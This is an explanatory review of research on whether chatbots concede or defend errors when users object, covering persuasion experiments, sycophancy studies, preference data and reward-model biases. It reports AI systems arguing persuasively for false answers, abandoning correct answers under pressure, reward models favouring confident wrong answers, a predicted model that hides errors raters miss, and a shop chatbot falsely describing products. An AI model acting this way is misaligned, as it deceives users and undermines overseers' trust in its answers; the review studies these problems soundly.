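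### Arguing with an assistant that is always wrong

In those studies, the rater reads an answer and judges it. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* comes closer to testing persistence, because participants could argue with an assistant that kept defending its answer.

Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and said how confident they were. They then discussed five of the questions with an assistant. The researchers told the assistant which answer to argue for and allowed it to make false claims. In the first four conversations, the assistant established a track record by arguing for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant.

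In the first experiment, 123 students saw the correct answer after each conversation. In the second, 128 students never saw it. The table shows how often participants adopted the assistant's answer after initially disagreeing with it.

| Assistant's record | First conversation, with feedback | Fourth, with feedback | Final, with feedback | Final, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 80% | 95% | 95% | 90% |
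| Right half the time | 77% | 54% | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 56% | 35% | 61% | 89% |

Without feedback, an assistant that had argued for four wrong answers in a row was as persuasive as one that had been right every time. With feedback, participants learned to distrust the assistant that was always wrong, as Tenney's results would suggest, and its success rate fell to 35% by the fourth conversation.

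An assistant that had been wrong four times in a row still persuaded 61% of participants on the final question. The researchers had saved the question each participant felt least sure about until last. Average confidence was 21% on these questions, compared with 91% on the earlier ones. The researchers estimated that about 40% of people would have switched anyway, on average across all the groups. But after four wrong answers, the sensible response to a two-choice question is to pick the answer the assistant argues against.

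The same participants rated this assistant's reliability 2.5 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for the one that was always right. They also found it less likeable, but most still took its advice.

Participants thought it about equally likely that the assistant had made honest mistakes (5.7 out of 7) and that someone had told it to argue for wrong answers (5.9). A user who catches a chatbot defending several wrong answers may therefore begin to suspect dishonesty.

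#### Does the truth have an advantage?

Participants in the first experiment adopted the assistant's answer in the first conversation, before it had a track record, 81% of the time when it was true and 61% when it was false, a gap that could be due to chance. The figures were 88% and 54% in the second experiment, and 84% and 57% across the two experiments, a clear difference.

The advantage depended on how sure participants were initially. The researchers estimated that true answers persuaded participants about 17 percentage points more often than false ones when participants were 90% confident in their own answer, but only about one point more often when they were 50% confident. People with firm views can test an argument against what they know, which would be hard for a rater who has no idea what the capital of Australia is.

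Firm views didn't always prevent people from being persuaded, though. In the third experiment, the final question was the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the assistant argued for the wrong answer. Among people who received no feedback, the assistant with a record of wrong answers still persuaded 48%, as mentioned earlier, and the one with a perfect record persuaded 38%.

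A chatbot that defends its answer may convince some raters who know about an error that there isn't one, which blurs the distinction between raters who know and raters who don't. However, confidence was a poor guide to knowledge on these questions, since about 45% of the answers that people across the study gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. Someone with firsthand knowledge, such as a Canberra resident, would be much harder to persuade.

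The third experiment also asked participants how likeable the assistant was, which is the closest this study comes to measuring approval. When participants saw the correct answers, they liked the assistant that was always right more than the one that was always wrong. When they didn't see the answers, there was no significant difference in likeability, but they found the assistant that was always wrong less persuasive and more deceptive.

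### Hedging before anyone objects

A chatbot can also express doubt in its first answer. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. Three groups saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was right half the time, and a fourth had no AI help. Everyone could search the web.

One AI group saw plain answers. In the other two, half of the answers began with a first-person hedge ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or an impersonal one ("It's not clear, but..."). The table shows the results, with willingness to use the system rated out of five.

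| Group | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly | Willing to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.25 |
| First-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.91 |
| Impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.36 |
| No AI | n/a | 74.2% | n/a |

First-person hedges made people less likely to agree with the AI and more likely to answer correctly, but also less willing to use it. People rated the system about as trustworthy with these hedges (3.86 out of 5) as without them (3.90), though one participant complained that the system was "very non-committal". Impersonal hedges had weaker effects that could be due to chance, and they didn't make people less willing to use the system.

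Participants' explanations suggest why the wording mattered. Of those who saw first-person hedges, 20.7% blamed the AI's limitations, compared with 7.4% of those who saw impersonal hedges. The impersonal group more often thought the question was hard or the available information unreliable. This resembles the finding that people relied more on an AI that attributed its error to outside information than on one that admitted a limitation.

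Hedging also lowered participants' accuracy when the AI was right. In the impersonal group, they answered 94.8% of those questions correctly when the AI sounded sure and 83.1% when it hedged. The researchers assigned hedges without regard to accuracy, so participants could not use them to judge which answers to doubt. A chatbot that hedged mainly when it was likely to be wrong might lose less approval. The researchers cite an experiment by Radensky et al. with a music recommender, in which accurate signals of confidence increased trust the most.

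The 2025 experiment with Theta didn't test hedging, so it neither confirms nor contradicts these results. Kim and colleagues, reviewing other research, note that only some ways of communicating uncertainty help people rely on AI appropriately.

A chatbot that hedges ("I'm not sure, but I think it's Sydney") expresses doubt about its answer without withdrawing it, so the user is free to believe it. Participants still agreed with 73.4% of the answers that came with a first-person hedge. A chatbot that concedes ("I was wrong, it isn't Sydney") tells the user not to believe its earlier answer. Participants were less willing to use a hedging system, but we can't infer from that how much approval a concession would lose.

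However, Tenney's witnesses lost less credibility over errors they had been unsure about. By the same logic, a chatbot that had hedged about Sydney might lose less credibility when it admits the mistake than one that had sounded certain. The medical experiment didn't test this, because nobody challenged the AI's answers.

### From first answers to challenged ones

The persuasion study gives a rough idea of b in the break-even calculation, which is how strongly uninformed raters might believe a defended answer. Before the final conversation in the second experiment, participants were on average 23% confident in their own answer, on a scale where 0% means undecided. That amounts to giving the assistant's answer about a 38% chance of being right. The conversation raised this by about 45 percentage points, to roughly 83%.

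The invented value of b, 60%, now looks too low for a chatbot that argues well. To make up the difference, raters would have to give a concession a lot of credit for candour or value the replacement answer. The estimates of that credit for robots and voice assistants were much smaller than this, between about 0.11 and 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1.

But 83% may be too high for an ordinary challenge. The researchers had told the assistant to be as persuasive as possible, and participants had no financial incentive to get the answer right. Participants also openly disagreed with the assistant in only 31% of conversations across all four experiments, though about half of them asked probing questions. A user who says "that's wrong, and here is the government's website" gives a rater much more reason to doubt the chatbot. Without such evidence, a rater has to choose between two unsupported claims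 and may side with whichever party sounds better informed.

In the fourth experiment, participants chatted with either GPT-5 or another person, without being told which. In first conversations where the two sides disagreed, GPT-5 won people over 83% of the time, while human persuaders did so 50% of the time. The human persuaders often knew little about the question, and their messages were about a quarter as long as GPT-5's.

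The style of the defence also seems to matter. Assistants that flattered the participant in their first message were more likely to succeed, even after the researchers accounted for how the participant had opened the conversation. This is only a correlation, and GPT-5 flattered people much less than GPT-4.5 did. Phrases such as "I get why you'd think that, but..." were associated with failure when the researchers analysed each tactic separately, but not when they analysed all the tactics together. The researchers didn't test apologising without conceding.

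Insistence alone is much less effective. In the third experiment, some participants saw only a message stating which answer was correct, with no argument and no chance to reply. It persuaded 17% of them on the final question, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation. Theta's unexplained answers also got poor ratings for justification, whether they were right or wrong. A chatbot that responds to a challenge by repeating "It is Sydney" may therefore convince few doubters, and the defence most likely to win approval gives plausible reasons for the wrong answer.

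## Do chatbot users prefer an assistant that gives way or one that stands firm?

People tend to like being agreed with, so a user who has just objected to an answer may approve of a concession whether or not the chatbot was wrong. Several experiments have compared agreeable chatbots with firmer ones, but "giving way" can mean either admitting an error or dropping a correct answer. In the table, the correct answer is always Canberra.

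| First answer | User's objection | What the chatbot does | Agrees with the user | Ends on the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | "It's Canberra" | Concedes a real error | Yes | Yes |
| Canberra | "It's Sydney" | Abandons a correct answer | Yes | No |
| Sydney | "It's Canberra" | Defends an error | No | No |
| Canberra | "It's Sydney" | Keeps a correct answer | No | Yes |

Research on approval covers these cases unevenly. Sen and Lee tested concessions of real errors, as did *Who's Sorry Now*, while *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* instructed its assistants to defend their answers.

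Ratings of chatbots that abandon correct answers are even harder to find. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, challenged five assistants with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions, but nobody rated how much they liked its replies. The user experiments from 2025 and 2026 mostly compare general styles of conversation instead.

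### A firm assistant that users liked less

Naveed and Fain ran the most direct comparison of agreeable and firm chatbots. They used hidden instructions to create four versions of the same model, GPT-5.4-mini:

- The objective version put accuracy first, pointed out flaws even when nobody asked, and kept its position unless the user gave a real reason to change it.
- The baseline version had no extra instructions.
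- The soft-sycophantic version affirmed the user's view before gently raising concerns, and treated an objection as a strong reason to move towards the user.
- The hard-sycophantic version never told users they were wrong, and backed down if they objected.

All four versions scored between 53% and 54% on general knowledge questions when no user pressured them. Naveed and Fain then tested them on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, while a simulated user argued repeatedly for an incorrect or alternative answer. Under this pressure, the versions differed greatly in accuracy.

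In the first user study, 200 people each used one version to discuss three policy proposals: stronger content moderation on social media, a standard four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. The table shows each version's accuracy under pressure and how many points higher people rated it than the objective version on a five-point scale. The rating differences are adjusted for other factors.

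| Version | Accuracy under pressure | Respect, relative to objective | Satisfaction, relative to objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | n/a | n/a |
| Baseline | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Soft-sycophantic | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Hard-sycophantic | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

People also trusted the objective version 0.52 points less than the baseline. Its average ratings were still above the midpoint of 3, at 3.66 for respect, 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust.

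The accuracy scores in the table come from a test with a simulated user, while the ratings come from policy discussions, which had no correct answers to give up. The table therefore doesn't show that people prefer a chatbot that gives up correct answers. The study shows that firmness can lower approval, but it doesn't show how defending an error affects it.

Tone may explain some of the difference. The objective version was instructed to skip unnecessary praise and keep its replies short, so people may have disliked its manner more than its disagreement. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that they can't separate the two. The objective version may also have left people less sure of themselves. Their confidence in their own opinion fell in 13.9% of discussions with it and 3.6% of those with the baseline, although the evidence for an overall difference between versions was borderline.

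In the second study, 198 other people wrote two emails, one about receiving the wrong headphones and one about noisy neighbours. Each person got feedback from one of the four versions and then revised the emails. People added about 15 words on average with the objective version and about 7 with the soft-sycophantic version. Another language model graded the final emails, and their quality didn't differ significantly. Naveed and Fain report approval ratings only for the policy discussions, so we don't know whether people mind firmness less when they have asked for criticism.

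### Can a chatbot agree too much?

The two sycophantic versions gave way under pressure far more than the baseline, yet people didn't rate them significantly higher. The baseline was already quite agreeable, siding with the user in 72% to 80% of cases on tests where a neutral model would do so half the time.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found that extra agreement from a chatbot can backfire. Each of their 1,500 participants made ten decisions from a set of thirty, which included investing money, estimating probabilities and sharing money with a stranger. Some of the decisions had correct answers. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then consulted a chatbot before deciding.

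The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the participant's leaning. The gap was 59 points for a version instructed to be more sycophantic. People found this version less useful and less enjoyable, and there was weaker evidence that they were less keen to use it again. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that ordinary chatbots may already provide about as much validation as people want.

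In one experiment in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either took their side or didn't. They rated the supportive chatbot's replies about 9% higher in quality. That chatbot endorsed people's actions about as often as commercial chatbots do, so the experiment compared ordinary agreeableness with something firmer, and its result need not contradict the earlier findings. Together, the three studies suggest that approval falls when a chatbot is firmer than people are used to, but doesn't rise when it is more agreeable.

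How a chatbot gives way also matters. Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, had 224 people discuss self-driving cars with a chatbot that began with a balanced overview. It then either moved to the user's side or kept giving both sides, in a tone that was either neutral or full of praise. The table gives participants' ratings of the chatbot's authenticity on a seven-point scale.

| | Moved to the user's side | Stayed balanced |
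|---|---|---|
| Neutral tone | 4.09 | 3.71 |
| Complimentary tone | 3.55 | 4.03 |

People tended to trust a chatbot more when it seemed more authentic to them. Praise seems to have made a chatbot's change of position look like an attempt to please. A user might therefore believe "You're right, it's Canberra" more readily than "What a brilliant point! You're absolutely right, it's Canberra."

This evidence is fairly weak, though. People barely noticed the difference in tone, rating the complimentary chatbot 4.97 out of 7 for warmth and similar qualities and the neutral one 4.81. The balanced chatbot also wasn't defending a claim of its own, so it poorly represents one that insists on "Sydney".

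### When users want a fact

An earlier experiment found that people trusted an agreeable assistant less. Carro (2024), in *Flattering to Deceive*, gave 100 people three factual questions, such as the month Napoleon died. They answered each question and then gave a final answer after a chance to consult an assistant. They had to consult it on the first question but could ignore it on the other two. Half used ordinary ChatGPT, and half used a version instructed to agree with whatever they had said.

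Of the 50 people with ordinary ChatGPT, 47 (94%) consulted it and followed its answer every time, compared with 29 of the 50 (58%) with the agreeable version. Trust, measured by questionnaire, rose after using ordinary ChatGPT and fell after using the agreeable version, though by less than one point on every item.

Carro also showed half of each group the correct answer after each question, to test whether people distrusted the agreeable assistant for being wrong or for echoing them. Among users of the agreeable version, the fall in reported trust was statistically significant for those who saw the answers (p = 0.0016) but not for those who didn't (p = 0.26).

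Carro nevertheless concludes that the loss of trust didn't depend on seeing the answers. The questionnaire doesn't support this well, but people's behaviour does to some extent. Of the 25 or so people who used the agreeable version and never saw the answers, 16 (about 64%) consulted and followed it throughout, well below the 94% for ordinary ChatGPT. That figure may even overstate their trust, because following an assistant that echoes your guess just means sticking with your guess. Fifteen of those 16 people said its answers were unreliable or inaccurate, and 12 said this was because it agreed with them.

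The task probably explains much of the difference from Naveed and Fain's result. People discussing a four-day week can enjoy a chatbot that shares their view, and nothing in the conversation will prove that view wrong. But a user who wants to know when Napoleon died gains nothing from hearing their own guess repeated, and seeing the correct answers makes this failure obvious, much as a visible error does.

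Carro's experiment has other weaknesses. The agreeable version was so exaggerated that many people thought it was abnormal. Carro also excluded 70 of the original 170 participants, some of them because the agreeable version had malfunctioned and given accurate answers. And the assistant echoed people's first guesses without giving up an answer of its own, so the experiment is only indirect evidence of how users react when an assistant abandons a correct answer after a challenge.

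### Do the preferences used in training reward agreement?

The large datasets of human choices that developers use to train models also show what people approve of. Sharma and colleagues made the first detailed analysis of whether people in those datasets favor replies that agree with the user. They took 15,000 pairs of replies from HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which crowdworkers picked the more helpful of two replies. They used GPT-4 to compare the replies in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, assertiveness and whether the reply matched the user's beliefs, and then used a statistical model to estimate how each feature affected people's choices.

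Whether a reply matched the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of whether people chose it, though people also favored truthful replies. The effect of matching beliefs was modest, since no feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, returned to HH-RLHF and added two newer datasets. They used a language model to grade how far each reply validated the user and whether the user's claim was sound. Sharma and colleagues had not assessed whether the claims were sound. The table shows how often people preferred the more agreeable reply minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

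| Dataset | Who chose | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers playing the user | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Real users | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement that Sharma and colleagues found is still there, but it is weak. In all three datasets, the two replies were most often equally agreeable. In HH-RLHF and Community Alignment, the preference was stronger for valid factual claims than for invalid moral ones. People who prefer "You're right, it's Canberra" from a chatbot are rewarding both agreement and the correct answer.

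The worrying exception is Chatbot Arena, whose users strongly favoured replies that validated unsound moral or interpersonal claims, perhaps because they were judging answers to their own questions. The datasets also differ in topics, models and instructions, so we can't be sure that personal involvement explains the result.

Preference data may also contain very few challenges to an earlier answer. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, searched the dataset of about 260,000 preference pairs used to train the open model OLMo 3. Only 4% of the examples had more than one turn, and a text search found 11 in which the user made a factual correction. In all 11, both replies complied with the user, so none compared a concession with a defence. Language models rather than people supplied the preferences in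 this dataset, and datasets of human choices may contain more challenges.

### Separating honesty from agreement

Suppose a chatbot says that Australia's capital is Sydney, a user replies that it is Canberra, and the chatbot concedes. The user might like the concession because it is honest, because it is correct, or because it agrees with her. We can't tell which from her rating alone. If she had wrongly insisted on Sydney and the chatbot had given up the correct answer, the concession would have looked just as honest to her.

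The break-even calculation leaves out this credit for agreement. If we call it g, a concession earns c + v + g from the user who objected, and the break-even share of informed raters becomes:

k* = (b − c − v − g) / (b + d)

Naveed and Fain found a satisfaction gap of 0.64 points between the baseline and the objective version, or 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. If g is 0.16, the break-even share falls from 0.4 to 0.24, using the original invented values and assuming no replacement answer. This estimate is rough because the gap also reflects tone. But an experimenter who collected ratings only from users who had objected would mistake c + g for c, the credit for candour, and would estimate that credit at 0.36 instead of 0.2.

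A third-party rater, who reads the exchange but didn't raise the objection, has much less reason to reward agreement. Some of the evidence in favour of conceding comes from such people. The participants who preferred an entrepreneur to correct his profit figures were judging a mistake that a moderator had spotted, so their preference can't have come from the pleasure of being told they were right.

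Sharma and colleagues also had third parties judge replies. They wrote prompts in which a user stated one of 266 misconceptions, then showed crowdworkers one reply that convincingly agreed and one that corrected the user and explained why. The crowdworkers didn't necessarily hold the misconception and couldn't look anything up. They mostly preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise as false.

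But third parties don't always favour the firmer reply. In another experiment from *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, 804 people read about somebody else's conflict, in which most observers had judged the user to be wrong. They still rated a reply that took the user's side about 9% higher, the same percentage as people who discussed their own conflicts. This may be because the researchers had asked them to answer questions about the conflict from the user's perspective. HH-RLHF's crowdworkers also judged replies as if they had written the requests themselves, so using paid annotators doesn't automatically remove the preference for agreement.

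A third party may also know less than the user who objected, so an experiment would have to tell some raters the right answer. It could then show them all four cases from the start of this section. Suppose that informed raters' approval of a reply rises by g if it agrees with the user and by h if it ends on the right answer, and that the two effects add up. The difference in approval between conceding and defending an error is then g + h, and between abandoning and keeping a correct answer it is g − h. If those differences were 0.5 and −0.3, g would be 0.1 and h would be 0.4.

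Third-party ratings wouldn't predict how the user who objected would react, so researchers would need her rating too. If she rated the same concession higher than informed third parties did, the difference would roughly measure how much she valued being told she was right.

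## What would these judgments teach a model trained on approval?

Training on approval combines many people's choices into one score, so a model learns from the average rater rather than the best-informed one. If most of the people comparing two replies don't know that Canberra is the capital of Australia, the score can favour the reply in which the model insists it is Sydney.

### From choices to rewards

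Developers usually turn choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by comparing them in pairs. Each reply has a reward, r, and the probability that a rater prefers reply A to reply B is:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

The chance that a reply wins depends only on the gap between the two rewards. If the rewards are equal, each reply wins half the time, and if one reply's reward is higher by 1, that reply wins about 73% of the time.

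A reward model infers rewards from raters' choices. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual training rule, which penalises the reward model for assigning a low probability to the reply the rater chose. If raters compare replies A and B many times and a share p of them choose A, the penalty is smallest when A's reward minus B's equals ln(p / (1 − p)).

As an invented example, suppose that raters who know the first answer was wrong prefer a concession 80% of the time, and that raters who don't know prefer it 30% of the time. If 20% of raters know, the concession wins 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 40% of comparisons. The reward gap is then ln(0.4 / 0.6), or about −0.41, so the concession scores lower than the defence.

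| Informed raters | Concession wins | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | −0.85 |
| 20% | 40% | −0.41 |
| 40% | 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 60% | +0.41 |
| 100% | 80% | +1.39 |

The sign changes when 40% of raters are informed. The match with the 40% in the first example of the break-even calculation is a coincidence of the invented numbers. That calculation compared average approval, while this one counts choices.

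Hiring more raters doesn't help if the new ones are no better informed. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) make the same point about stressed raters in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*. Averaging over more data tends to cancel out random differences between raters, but not a shift that affects many raters in the same direction. The paper proposes a hypothesis and has no data on whether stress changes raters' choices.

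The next stage of training can turn a modest preference among raters into a strong tendency in the model. The language model is trained to produce replies with high rewards, with a penalty for moving far from its earlier behaviour. In the standard mathematical treatment, optimal training multiplies the odds of conceding by exp(gap / β), where β is the strength of the penalty. If a model initially concedes half the time and the gap is −0.41, it ends up conceding 40% of the time when β is 1. When β is 0.1, it concedes less than 2% of the time, even though 40% of raters' choices favoured conceding. Real training may stop well before reaching this optimum.

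Raters also know more about some subjects than others. If 60% can spot an error about a famous city, the gap is +0.41. If only 5% can spot an error about an obscure treaty, the concession wins 32.5% of comparisons and the gap is −0.73. A reward model that learns this difference could teach a chatbot to admit the errors that people notice and defend the ones they don't. This is worse than defending every error, because users who test the chatbot on subjects they know would conclude that it is honest about its mistakes. This is only a prediction, but it fits Wen and colleagues' finding that training on approval made wrong answers harder to catch.

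### What exactly does the rater judge?

The example assumes that raters compare two replies to the same objection. Both conversations therefore contain the original error, and the formula cancels anything they have in common. If saying "Sydney" lowers each conversation's reward by one point, the gap between the concession and the defence stays the same.

Seeing the replies side by side may also help the concession. A rater who reads "I was wrong, it's Canberra" next to "It is Sydney" has a reason to doubt the defence that she wouldn't have if she saw the defence alone. Raters who don't know the answer might therefore prefer concessions more often in side-by-side comparisons than separate ratings of each reply would suggest.

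By contrast, a user who rates a whole conversation is judging everything that happened in it, and a concession may have exposed an error that would otherwise have passed unnoticed. Conversations with concessions also tend to be ones in which something went wrong. Suppose that smooth conversations average 4.2 out of 5, those in which the chatbot admits an error average 3.2, and those in which it defends an error average 2.8. Conceding an error is rated higher than defending it. But if training compares every conversation with the overall average, which will be close to 4.2 when errors are rare, it will discourage the concession along with the mistake.

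Developers can avoid this by comparing only conversations that contain the same wrong answer and the same objection. They would then be measuring the effect of the reply.

Some companies may also want to train on how long people keep using a chatbot, which could reward apologies. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* found that apologies were associated with continued use, while clear errors and statements about what ChatGPT couldn't do were associated with less use. If these correlations are causal, training on engagement would favour "Sorry, it's Canberra" and discourage "I was wrong, I don't know". It might also favour apologies that leave the wrong answer uncorrected.

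### Trust scores are not preference labels

Most of the experiments on robots and AI systems recorded trust on a scale, and the Bradley-Terry formula can't use those scores directly. One reply can have the higher average trust score even when most people choose the other.

Ten hypothetical raters score both replies for trust. Six score the defence one point higher, and four score the concession three points higher. The concession's average is 0.6 points higher, about the size of the advantage that Pareek and colleagues found for apology over denial. But if each rater instead picks the reply they trust more, the defence wins 60% of the choices and the reward gap (concession minus defence) is −0.41. A few people who strongly dislike a false denial can raise the average for apologies without changing which reply most raters choose.

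For a trust score to predict a preference label, several things have to hold:

- The people giving the scores must know as much about the error as the people choosing between replies.
- They must be judging the reply and not the system's whole record.
- Trust must be what decides their choice. A rater might trust a candid reply more and still choose one that gives an answer.
- The reply with the higher average must also be the one that most raters score higher.

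The experiments with visible errors don't meet the first condition for any question that annotators can't check. Pareek's experiment also doesn't meet the second, because participants rated an AI after 30 pictures.

The same person may give conflicting answers when asked to rate options instead of choosing between them. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite research from 1971 in which people chose one option but gave the rejected one a higher value on a numerical scale. They argue that a label is a reasonable measure of preference when annotators understand the criteria in the same way, hold stable views, and use an interface that doesn't distort those views. Comparisons with a clear difference in quality probably meet these conditions, but a choice between a frank admission and a polished defence may not, since one annotator could take "helpful" to mean honest and another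 could take it to mean informative.

Unstable judgments can change what a dataset appears to show. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators from a dataset about harmful content, the majority verdict flipped for 18.6% of prompts. This doesn't prove that the remaining annotators were right, and people disagree more about harm than about facts such as capital cities.

The job-candidate experiment by John and colleagues is a better match because it recorded choices. For the engineering job, 72.9% chose the person who backed down, which implies a reward gap of about +0.99 under Bradley-Terry. For the motivational speaker job, 48.9% did, a gap of about −0.04. The same behaviour could therefore earn a large reward in one setting and almost none in another. However, those participants were all informed raters, and the paper's data deserve some caution.

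### How do reward models score doubt and agreement?

Real preference data may contain few direct comparisons between conceding and persisting. Blank and colleagues searched one large dataset and found none. A reward model trained on such data has to extrapolate from other features of a reply, such as how confident it sounds and whether it agrees with the user.

In 2024, Leng and colleagues took pairs of replies from a standard benchmark and attached a confidence score to each, between 7 and 10 for high confidence and between 0 and 3 for low. When the two replies were otherwise identical, the reward models they tested consistently scored the confident version higher, even if the reply was bad. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) found that most language models used as judges marked answers down for expressing uncertainty. Developers sometimes use such judges in place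 of human raters.

The bias persists in newer reward models. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five, including one that led a public leaderboard. They compared plain answers ("The answer is...") with the same answers preceded by a hedge ("I'm not entirely sure, but I think..."). A good reward model should score a hedged wrong answer above a plain wrong one, since the hedge at least warns the user. It should also score any right answer above any wrong one.

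In a separate test, they added the user's own suggestion to the question. They used only questions on which the reward model had scored the right answer highest without a suggestion, so if it then favoured a wrong answer, the suggestion was the reason. In the table, the hedging results come from MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, and the suggestion results cover four datasets.

| Reward model | Hedged wrong beats plain wrong | Hedged right beats plain wrong | Favours user's wrong suggestion | Favours user's right suggestion |
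|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 37.6% | 46.0% | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 2.9% | 30.9% | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 6.1% | 55.6% | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 28.3% | 56.8% | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 2.4% | 46.3% | 30.8% | 89.3% |

On MMLU, all five reward models usually scored a plain wrong answer above a hedged wrong one, and three usually scored it above a hedged right answer. The one exception on the other datasets was AllenAI-Llama-8B, which favoured hedged wrong answers over plain ones 62.6% of the time on a set of questions with plausible distractors.

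These two biases would affect concessions in different ways. "You're right, it's Canberra" sounds sure and agrees with the user, so it should score well. A similar reply would probably score well even if the user had wrongly suggested Melbourne and the chatbot had accepted it. "I was wrong, and I'm not sure what the capital is" uses wording that these reward models mark down. If the user only said "that doesn't sound right", the chatbot would have no suggestion to agree with, and a confident defence of Sydney might score higher.

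That is still a prediction, since a model can say "I was wrong" with complete confidence. Fein and colleagues also put the user's suggestion before the first answer, so their experiment contained no objection and no admission of error.

One study found that the bias against hedging was fairly easy to remove. The researchers identified a direction in the reward model's internal activity that distinguished hedged answers from plain ones, and subtracted it before calculating the reward. The average penalty for hedging a right answer fell from about 23 percentage points to roughly zero, with no loss of accuracy on a general benchmark. The same method did not work for the bias toward agreement, because reducing the reward for agreeing with wrong suggestions also reduced the reward for agreeing with right ones or caused other problems. Separating honesty from agreement is just as difficult with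 human raters.

Chatbots often sound sure when they are wrong. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of models' wrong answers carried no hedge. Models hedged more often when wrong than when right (24.7% against 11.1%), but 40.2% of the unhedged answers were wrong. These figures don't show that reward models caused the overconfidence. Leng and colleagues come closer to showing that, since they compared models before and after preference training and found that the trained versions stated higher confidence.

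Models may also fail to correct themselves because they have seen few examples of self-correction. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, counted words such as "wait" and "however" in several common training datasets for models that answer without extended reasoning. The typical example contained none. Tsui then inserted errors into the user's message or into the model's own unfinished reply. On average, 14 models were 64.5% less successful at correcting an error in their own reply than the same error in the user's message.

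Training one model on 5,306 examples of reasoning, many with self-corrections, reduced this gap by 76%. Tsui also suggests, but doesn't test, that people prefer polished replies to ones with visible corrections. Because nobody objected to the errors in the model's own reply, the experiment measures whether a model notices a mistake more than whether it will admit one when challenged. A chatbot's refusal to concede also doesn't prove that raters rewarded it for refusing.

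### Can raters or graders be better informed?

The most direct remedy is to tell raters the right answer. In the invented example, the concession would then win 80% of comparisons instead of 40%. Giving raters a search engine or a list of sources might do the same for some questions. Not every rater needs to know the answer, since in the example the concession wins more than half of comparisons once over 40% of raters know it.

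However, a tool that is often wrong could make matters worse. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) added hedges to an AI's messages. When only wrong messages were hedged, people's acceptance of them fell from 59% to 34%, with no clear effect on right ones. When hedges were placed according to the AI's own uncertainty, 31% of them were on right messages, and acceptance of those messages fell from 87% to 49%. A tool that wrongly flags correct answers might similarly lead annotators to prefer concessions that the chatbot should not have made.

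If an answer key exists, developers can also score answers without raters. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) proposes a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer, with the developer choosing the penalty λ. If a model estimates that its answer has probability p of being correct, the expected reward for giving it is p − λ(1 − p). Answering therefore has a higher expected reward than "I don't know" only if p is above λ / (1 + λ), which is 50% when λ is 1 and 80% when λ is 4.

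Under this rule, a model whose answer was challenged would learn to keep "Sydney" only if it were sufficiently sure. Saying "I was wrong, I don't know" would score higher than defending an error, whatever raters thought of the admission. But the rule doesn't reward the admission itself, so a model that switched to "Canberra" without acknowledging its mistake would score the same as one that admitted it. The rule also needs an answer key, which is hard to write for the advice and explanations that people often want from chatbots.

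Leng and colleagues tried to do without answer keys. One of their methods retrains the reward model to favour high confidence on the replies that raters chose and low confidence on those they rejected. On one set of arithmetic problems, it reduced the mismatch between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy by 6.44 percentage points. But the method treats raters' choices as a stand-in for the truth, so if they chose the defence of Sydney, it would teach the model to defend Sydney with more confidence.

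### Rating replies after the outcome

Another way to inform raters is to let them see the outcome before they judge. Liang and colleagues trained the more successful chatbot in their shop experiment on judgments made after a simulated purchase. A language model played the shopper, decided what to buy, learned whether the product had the required feature, and then chose which of two chatbots had served it better. The chatbot could still mislead the shopper, but that couldn't change the simulated outcome.

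In simulations, training on immediate judgments raised satisfaction but led to worse purchases. In one example, the resulting chatbot falsely claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution, while a chatbot trained on hindsight judgments correctly said that none did. Among human participants, 64% of those who bought through the first chatbot regretted their purchase, compared with 23% for the second. Yet the second chatbot received only slightly less immediate approval.

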